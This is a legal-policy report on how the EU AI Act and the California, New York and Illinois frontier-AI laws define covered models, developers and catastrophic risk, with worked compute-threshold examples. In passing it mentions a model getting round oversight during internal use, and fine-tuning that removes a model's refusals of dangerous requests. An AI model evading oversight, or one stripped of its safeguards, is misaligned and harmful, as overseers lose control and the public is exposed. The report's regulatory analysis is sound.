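# Frontier Model and Catastrophic Risk Definitions in EU, California and New York Law, and How One Safety Framework Can Meet Them

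## The laws, the framework documents they require and the definitions now in force

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce the risk of very large harms, such as a biological attack or a billion-dollar cyberattack. The AI Act is a regulation that applies across the EU and also governs many other uses of AI, but only its rules for general-purpose models matter here. The two state laws are much narrower. Each law applies only to certain models, companies and harms, and the EU defines these differently from the two states. A developer that operates in all three places therefore has to write its safety rules to fit more than one set of definitions.

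The models in question are foundation models, the kind that underlies products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). The AI Act calls much the same thing a "general-purpose AI model".

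Developers make such a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The laws repeatedly use two figures, 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 FLOP (ten times as much). Both figures are totals, not speeds, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, mistakenly describes the unit as operations "per second".

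The same analysis quotes the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened on frontier models, which thought training compute works best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Compute is not meant to measure how dangerous a model is.

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The large AI companies started publishing these documents voluntarily. The frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to further tests or stronger safeguards. Google, for example, defined a "critical capability level" for hacking as the point where a model could significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy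 and Consumer Protection quoted, Google disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning line set below that level. Legislators in California and New York gave nearly identical reasons for making frameworks mandatory. They found that the leading developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer was providing information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public.

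### What each law requires, and from whom

In the EU, the duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in most cases means models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, maintains a comparison of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026. According to the comparison, companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

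The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate risk, secure their models and report incidents. The framework document comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how they will assess and mitigate systemic risks, how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and who inside the company is responsible for what. They also send the AI Office a separate report on each model with systemic risk before they place it on the EU market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not. A provider that has not signed must still manage the risk and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signatories must publish a summary of their framework only if, and only as far as,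 this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

In California publication is the heart of the scheme. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish on its website a frontier AI framework. The statute lists ten topics for the document, among them:

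- the capability thresholds the developer uses, and the mitigations it applies on the basis of its assessments
- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the response to critical safety incidents
- risks from the developer's own internal use of its models, including a model getting round oversight

A "large" frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Other frontier developers do not need a framework, but they must still publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

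In AGORA's text, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a framework, or fails to comply with its own, is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A voluntary promise therefore becomes enforceable once the company puts it in the framework, which gives developers some reason to be careful about what they promise. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have reporting duties but face no civil penalty under that clause for failing to meet them.

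New York will require the same document from the same companies from 1 January 2027. The current text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and its ten framework topics follow California's almost word for word. But while California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. METR reads this as requiring a more detailed framework, which seems right, though nobody yet knows how much detail will be enough.

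The New York law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. Before a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, it must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change. The office can make rules, which under the statute may include requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If a developer lacks a framework or breaks it, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The office itself can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

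Illinois has joined them with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to METR, it covers the same models, companies and harms as SB 53 and shares New York's 72-hour reporting period. A large frontier developer needs a disclosure statement on file from 1 January 2027, renewed annually, and the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin on 1 January 2028. Unlike the other laws, SB 315 requires the developer to hire an independent third party each year, with no financial interest in the company, to check whether it wrote, published and followed its framework and issued the required transparency reports. The developer then has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. METR calls this a procedural audit, in which the auditor examines whether the company met its obligations but does not judge whether the models are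 safe. The audit still matters a good deal to the person writing the framework, because a vague commitment is hard to audit and the auditor must explain any material deviation in writing.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, could displace much of this if passed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill uses the same 10^26 threshold and would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In September it was still waiting for a committee hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

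### Which model, which company, which harm

A company can work out its position under any of these laws by asking which models the law covers, which companies owe the duties, and which harms the framework must address. The answer to one question does not settle the others. A small company may have trained a covered model and still not owe a framework, and a company that clearly owes one may be unsure whether it must cover harms such as fraud or mass manipulation.

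| Law | Which model | Which company | Which harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, presumed covered above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add or exempt models | Any provider placing it on the EU market; no revenue test | Systemic risk: large-scale harm, with no casualty or damage figure |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; framework only above $500 million revenue | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind |
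| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As California | As California | As California |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from 1 January 2027) | As California | As California | As California |

The New York State Senate bill's definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer match California's clause for clause, including the list of exclusions. A developer that has determined whether SB 53 covers it has therefore nearly determined whether the New York bill does, but the New York bill also requires that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State.

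Complying with the EU rules takes the most work. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the AI Act can cover a company that no state law does. METR lists four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The state definitions have no counterpart to harmful manipulation, but they include murder, assault, extortion and theft committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, which the Code does not list as separate risks.

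### New York's two sets of definitions

There are two sets of New York figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 19 December 2025, but that text is very different from the one that will apply.

Its central term was "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, caused or materially enabled by a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. "Compute cost" meant the price of the compute for the final training run, at average published cloud prices in the United States when training began.

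Developers often use a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. Under the December text, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, however few operations it took. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models, regardless of revenue.

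The earlier version also imposed heavier duties. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban the current act does not contain. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

Hochul signed the bill using a New York practice called the chapter amendment, in which the governor agrees to sign on condition that legislators pass agreed changes soon afterwards. She has used the practice actively, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), and in this case she used it to keep the state's law from going substantively further than SB 53. City & State (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's law almost verbatim, and that legislative leaders strengthened it before she signed. They presumably won the provisions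 that exceed SB 53, such as the 72-hour deadline, the new office and the higher penalty for repeat violations. The argument for copying California was consistency, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce "patchwork policy" for companies that operate across state lines.

Hochul signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, the date of MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The bill replaces the December article with a new one. The December act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, so the old article may have been in force for the eight days before the amendment. In practice, no company had to organise itself around the old definitions. The amendment immediately postponed the start of the whole act to 1 January 2027 and set the repeal and replacement for the same day,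 so the old article will not govern any frontier model from that date.

MLex described the amendment as an expansion because it added reporting and registration duties, while City & State described the governor's opening proposal as a significant weakening. On the definitions alone, the result is mixed, because fewer companies must write a framework but those that do must plan for smaller disasters. A young company with $50 million in revenue that has spent $150 million on compute for a single model of more than 10^26 operations was a large developer under the December text, with every duty that entailed, but it need not write a framework under the current text. An incident of a kind both texts cover that kills 60 people would have fallen below the old casualty threshold but meets the new one.

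The old figures are still easy to find in summaries that were correct when published. One in the National Law Review, written while the bill awaited signature, sets out the $100 million and $5 million tests in full. Official papers can be outdated too. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told its members that the RAISE Act required independent audits and protected whistleblowers. The bill that Hochul signed does neither, and the committee's footnote links to an earlier version of the bill.

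A source's terms are the quickest way to tell whether it describes the repealed article or the current one. The repealed article used "critical harm", "large developer" and "safety and security protocol", while the current one uses "catastrophic risk", "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". Section numbers can mislead because the new article reuses the old numbering. For example, subdivision 7 of section 1420 of the General Business Law used to define critical harm and now defines a frontier AI framework.

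### Where California's figures came from

New York adopted California's numbers, so the reasons for them lie in California's legislative history. The compute figure is the oldest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high training thresholds in American bills to President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024, also used the 10^26 figure, along with a requirement that the model cost over $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 still kept the 10^26 threshold, which did not change at any later stage.

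The other figures changed. As amended on 8 July 2025, SB 53 defined catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. At the hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out an amendment, which the bill's author had accepted, that added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year. The committee wanted to avoid burdening smaller startups, and noted that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had recently used the same figure in its own transparency proposal.

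By the draft of 5 September the revenue figure had risen to $500 million and the number of people had fallen to more than 50. Both figures became law. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for the committee's hearing of 11 September, listed the higher revenue figure among amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Other amendments on the list removed independent audits, which were to have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

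The recorded reasons for the revenue test, at both levels, concern the burden on companies and the politics of passing the bill. The committee offered no evidence that a developer with $400 million in revenue is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one with $600 million. The test was meant to identify firms that can afford the paperwork, so the lack of evidence is not a serious flaw, but the $500 million threshold should not be read as a judgement about risk.

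The change from 100 people to 50 is harder to explain. Unlike the other amendments, it brings more incidents within the law. The committee's list of changes does not mention it, and its discussion of the definition gives the new number without a reason. The change may have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for narrower wording elsewhere (the July draft had counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident), but that is a guess. The committee's opening summary also shortens the test to "more than 50 deaths", although the statute counts serious injuries too. A framework that copied the summary would leave out an incident with ten deaths and a hundred serious injuries, which the law includes.

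## Which models are covered: counting training compute

The compute figure is a sensible starting point for a developer, because a model trained with too little computing power usually falls outside all of these laws, however large the company behind it. The arithmetic is easy, but it takes more judgement to decide which operations to count, and which company the total belongs to when one company further trains another's model.

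The EU and the states also use their figures differently. California and New York define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but the provider can try to rebut that presumption.

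### The steps, in order

A company can classify a model as follows:

1. Check that the model is general enough to count at all.
2. Before the main training run, estimate the total compute, including any planned fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generation of training data.
3. Compare the total with 10^25 FLOP for the EU and 10^26 operations for the states.
4. If the total is above 10^25, or will be, notify the European Commission within two weeks and attach any argument that the model should not count.
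5. Add each later round of training to the total and compare again.
6. If the model started out as another company's model, apply the separate rules for modified models.

Large language models nearly always pass the generality check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test under which a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow job is not covered, even above that threshold. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include a speech transcriber, a chess player and a weather model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP.

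The state definition of a foundation model has no minimum size, but it requires broad training data and general output, which should exclude the same narrow models. Both regimes would presumably exclude a model trained only on protein sequences, however much compute its training used, even though biological weapons are among the main risks these laws address.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them needs a good reason.

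### The states' fixed line

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers and a scoring method rewards the better ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the rule word for word.

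A company therefore cannot reset the count by giving a new version a new name. Suppose it trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 1.5 × 10^25 on each of two upgrades. The first upgrade brings the total to 9.5 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold, and the second brings it to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over.

A company can become a frontier developer even earlier. The term covers a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore qualifies when the run starts, months before anyone can test what the model can do.

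SB 53 has no procedure for exempting a model above the compute threshold or covering one below it, and New York's definitions add none. SB 53 also does not mention several kinds of computing, such as failed runs, safety tests and the generation of training data. This omission will not matter for most companies, because their totals will be far from 10^26 operations however they count.

### The EU's presumption, and the ways round it

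The 10^25 figure is still in force. The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments, and the figure is unchanged.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider at most two weeks to file a notification, counted from the day the model passes the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before they use it, so the European Commission expects them to estimate training compute before they begin pre-training, the long first run that builds a model's general abilities. The two weeks can therefore run out before training starts. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has nothing to file yet, but it should keep tracking the total while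 it develops the model.

When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to include any other information relevant to the model's abilities, such as its size, data and training techniques.

A provider above the threshold would naturally argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to change as models improve, and it also considers how far a model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a much better case than one whose model took 9 × 10^25, and its case should get easier to make as the gap between its model and the leading ones widens.

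The provider's argument cannot rely on safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a model still poses its risks after the provider has mitigated them, and the provider must continue to assess and mitigate them. Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can later make the model subject to those duties again.

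The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex 13*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of compute. Article 51 allows designation for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of a high-impact model, so a model with unremarkable abilities and a very wide reach could in principle qualify. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision, and it must wait another six months after a refusal.

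If a provider passes 10^25 FLOP and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model, and the duties then apply from the day the model met the condition. The provider also risks a fine under the Act of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027.

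### What goes into the EU total

The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes any compute used to directly adjust the model's weights, so pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all count.

The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. The provider must include the compute used to generate data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

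A merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train its source models. If a company averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the 10^25 threshold, although neither source model does.

The Commission also gives examples of computing that a provider can leave out, and warns that the list may change:

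- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something
- training a parent model from which the provider distils a new one
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
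- repeating calculations in order to save memory

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such list. They clearly include reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether generating synthetic data is part of a "training run". A company close to 10^26 operations would benefit from recording the compute for each component separately, so that it can give a total under either reading.

The EU accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. The provider should also document its assumptions. The state laws set no tolerance.

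### Two ways to make the estimate

One way for a provider to count training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the average fraction of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission takes the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that the chips achieve half of it. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. Reaching 10^26 would take the same chips nearly eight months.

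The other way works from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two occur when the model makes its prediction (the forward pass), and about four when the training procedure works out how to correct the model (the backward pass).

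The Commission offers the formula for some large, dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Using their full parameter count in the formula would overstate training compute, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so their developers should count the operations directly or estimate compute from hardware use.

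### Three models

The formula gives the following results for three invented models.

| Model | Calculation | Total | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the state line (10^26)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 × 70 billion × 19 trillion | 8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| B | 6 × 330 billion × 20 trillion | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| C | 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10^25, plus 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

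Model B is easy to classify because its training compute is so far from both thresholds that no plausible error would change the result. Its developer must notify the Commission and take on the EU's systemic-risk duties, but none of the state laws applies.

Model A is close enough to the EU threshold that a true figure 30% above the estimate would put it just over, at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rely on an honest estimate, but it has little room for further training. Suppose it releases Model A and later spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the life of the same model, so the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer must notify the Commission.

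Model C exceeds the state threshold only because of its reinforcement learning compute. A developer that counted only pre-training would get 9 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that SB 53 did not apply. Even the full estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 doesn't settle whether the California law applies, because with the 30% error that the EU allows, the true total could be as low as 7.7 × 10^25. The sensible course is to treat the model as covered, especially since its developer must already meet the more demanding EU rules.

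### When another company modifies the model

Many companies never train a large model from scratch but take someone else's and train it further. If every such company became a provider, the EU's duties would fall on many small businesses. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that small modifications should not trigger all of those duties.

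Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It chose a relative figure because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It also reasoned that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the systemic risk.

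A third of Model C's total is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Model C is below that threshold and does not normally become a provider, but one that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP does. Because Model C has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the second outsider must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and mitigate risk.

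The result depends on knowing Model C's total, which its developer may never have disclosed. If the outsider cannot be expected to know the total and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Both modifications are far above that. An outsider that spends 2 × 10^25 therefore avoids the provider's duties if it can find or estimate Model C's total, but takes them on for the same work if it cannot. Anyone planning a large modification has reason to ask the original developer for the total first.

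The one-third rule also has an odd result for companies that use the same amount of compute. A company that trains a new model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk, while a company that uses as much to improve the far more capable Model C may have no provider duties.

However, the one-third rule is only an indication. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines leave the degree of change to case-by-case assessment. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take very little compute but might well change its systemic risk significantly. An outsider below the one-third mark should therefore write down why its changes are not significant, rather than rely on the fraction alone.

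Who modifies the model also matters. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests that who controls the weights may help determine whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model.

The state laws give a quite different result. The modified model is still a frontier model in both cases, because the count includes the original training run and now totals 1.3 × 10^26 or 1.5 × 10^26 operations. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The outsider has used 2 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^25 operations of its own, well below 10^26, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer in either case.

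An outsider who modifies Model C does not seem to inherit the 1.1 × 10^26 operations used to train it. One can argue otherwise, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and those include the compute of the original run. But on that reading, adding almost any compute would make the outsider a frontier developer, even a university group that fine-tuned Model C for an afternoon. That seems too broad, and it fits poorly with the words "the person has used".

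The natural reading leaves a gap. Suppose an outsider takes Model B, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and trains it with another 7 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. Yet neither Model B's developer nor the outsider used enough compute on its own to be a frontier developer, so nobody owes the state any duties for the model. If Model B's developer had done the extra training itself, it would have become a frontier developer. In the EU, the outsider would clearly be a provider, because it used well over a third of the original compute.

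Under SB 53, the risks that a large frontier developer must manage include those arising from deploying its models, and to "deploy" a model includes making it available to a third party for modification. If Model C's developer publishes the weights, its framework therefore has to address foreseeable modifications, even by outsiders who have no duties of their own.

### Distilled models

According to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, AI companies often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The smaller model can retain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the training compute, so it can easily fall below a compute threshold that the larger model exceeded.

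New York's clause on distilled models has been repealed, and neither state's current definitions mention distillation. The better view is that a small model distilled from Model C is a frontier model only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations, because distillation usually trains a separate model and leaves the parent unchanged. Someone could still argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the parent, which would add the parent's compute to the total. That argument is stronger when a developer starts from a trimmed copy of the parent's weights, since it is then modifying an earlier model.

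In the EU, the provider leaves out the compute used to train the parent but includes the compute used to generate private training data, which can be most of the total when the parent is large. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which Model C generated 1 trillion. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so Model C's trillion tokens add 1 × 10^24, for a total of 2.8 × 10^24, well below the EU line. If the company instead has Model C generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps only the best tenth, generation takes 1 × 10^25 and the total rises to about 1.2 × 10^25. This puts the model above the line, even though its size and the amount of text it was trained on are the same.

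If Model C's own provider makes the small model, there may be no need to count its training compute. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats whatever a provider develops downstream of the pre-training run as the same model. On that view, the small version has systemic risk because Model C does. A provider could argue that a small model trained from scratch has its own pre-training run, and the guidelines do not fully rule this out. It would be safer to assess the small version together with Model C.

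### How many models are above each line

Anyone counting the models above each threshold has to rely on estimates. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets and other confidential information. Even a complete list would not match the number of models above 10^25, because it would include models designated despite being below that threshold and omit any whose providers had persuaded the Commission not to classify them as having systemic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not provide for a list of frontier models. The transparency report that a frontier developer must publish with a new model covers its release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses, but not its training compute.

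In its comparison, METR treats OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, among others, as subject to the state laws as well as the EU's. If that is right, each of the four has trained, or at least begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, which gives a rough minimum of four models above that threshold. The number above 10^25 must be at least as high, and is probably much higher, because it also includes every model of Model B's size.

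Going beyond that minimum means guessing at figures that companies keep private. Suppose an analyst knows that a model has 330 billion parameters but can only estimate its training data at between 10 and 60 trillion tokens. The formula then gives between 2 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is certainly above the EU line but may or may not be above the states' line. Two careful analysts could therefore reach quite different counts of models above 10^26 without either making a mistake.

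### Whether compute is a sensible test

The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. This matters because these laws aim to prevent harm that depends on what a model can do, and the link between compute and ability is loose in at least three ways.

Distillation is the most obvious case. A small model trained on Model C's answers may be nearly as useful as Model C to someone planning a cyberattack, but the state laws would probably not cover it.

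Better training methods gradually reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so equally capable models can fall below the thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed halves every year. A developer could then match Model C with 5.5 × 10^25 operations after one year, which is below the state threshold, and with 7 × 10^24 after four years, which is below the EU's. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise the EU's figure.

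The last weakness is that none of the thresholds includes inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers rather than when it trains. Many models now give better answers if they can reason at length first, but counting inference compute would not help much. If Model B reasons for a million tokens over a single question, it uses about 7 × 10^17 operations, roughly one sixty-millionth of what its training took. That much reasoning may make a real difference to the answer, but it would add almost nothing to a total measured against 10^25.

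Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that every alternative is harder to apply before training, when a company can estimate how much compute it will use but cannot yet test the model. SB 53 also favours definitions of this kind, since it requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and to aim for tests that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

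Compute does well on the first two counts, though less well than it used to. For example, Model C's pre-training run was predictable, but a company may decide only later on the kind of reinforcement learning that took the model over the state-law threshold. Synthetic data adds to the uncertainty because a company may not know at the outset how much of that data it will discard.

Mainly outsiders with legal powers can check the figure. A regulator that can demand chip records can multiply four numbers to see whether a company's estimate is plausible. The Commission receives the estimate with the notification and can require information from providers. Journalists and researchers usually have to guess. Still, arguing over an amount of compute is easier than arguing over whether a model is dangerous, because the results of danger tests depend on who ran them and how hard they tried.

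Compute seems good enough for a first filter. The EU's version is better than the states' because the Commission can correct it when it wrongly includes or misses a model. But the EU measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, so a model that could help with an attack today could leave the class in a few years because others had overtaken it, even though it would still be just as useful to an attacker.

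The California and New York laws have no case-by-case correction. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary. The act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models, and a developer's framework need only apply to its frontier models. A company that sells a distilled version of Model C can therefore leave that version out of its California framework.

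## Which companies are covered: revenue, affiliates and place of business

A developer whose model passes the compute thresholds has duties under the California and New York laws that depend mainly on its revenue. The EU's duties apply to whoever puts the model on the European market, regardless of the company's size.

To classify a company:

1. Identify the legal entity that trained the model or began to, and the computing power it has used or intends to use. More than 10^26 operations makes it a frontier developer.
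2. List its affiliates, meaning everyone who controls it, everyone it controls, and everyone with the same controlling owner.
3. Add up the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates for the last full calendar year. More than $500 million makes it a large frontier developer.
4. For New York, check whether anyone develops, deploys or operates the model there, even in part.
5. For the EU, ignore revenue and find out who first makes the model available on the EU market, and under whose name.
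6. Redo the revenue calculation every January and whenever control of the company changes.

### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

Compute alone makes a company a frontier developer, from the day the training run starts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the term covers anyone who "plans to train" a frontier model, but the statute doesn't cover a company that only plans to train one. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it after 6 × 10^25 presumably stops being a frontier developer, because it has not used enough compute and no longer intends to, though neither act deals with abandoned runs.

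Most companies that work with frontier models are not frontier developers. New York's definition excludes companies that only use, license or host someone else's model, or build applications on it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition is the same.

The two classes of developer have the following duties:

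| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes, with basic facts such as languages and intended uses | Yes, adding summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
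| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also about whether it follows its framework |
| Protect staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
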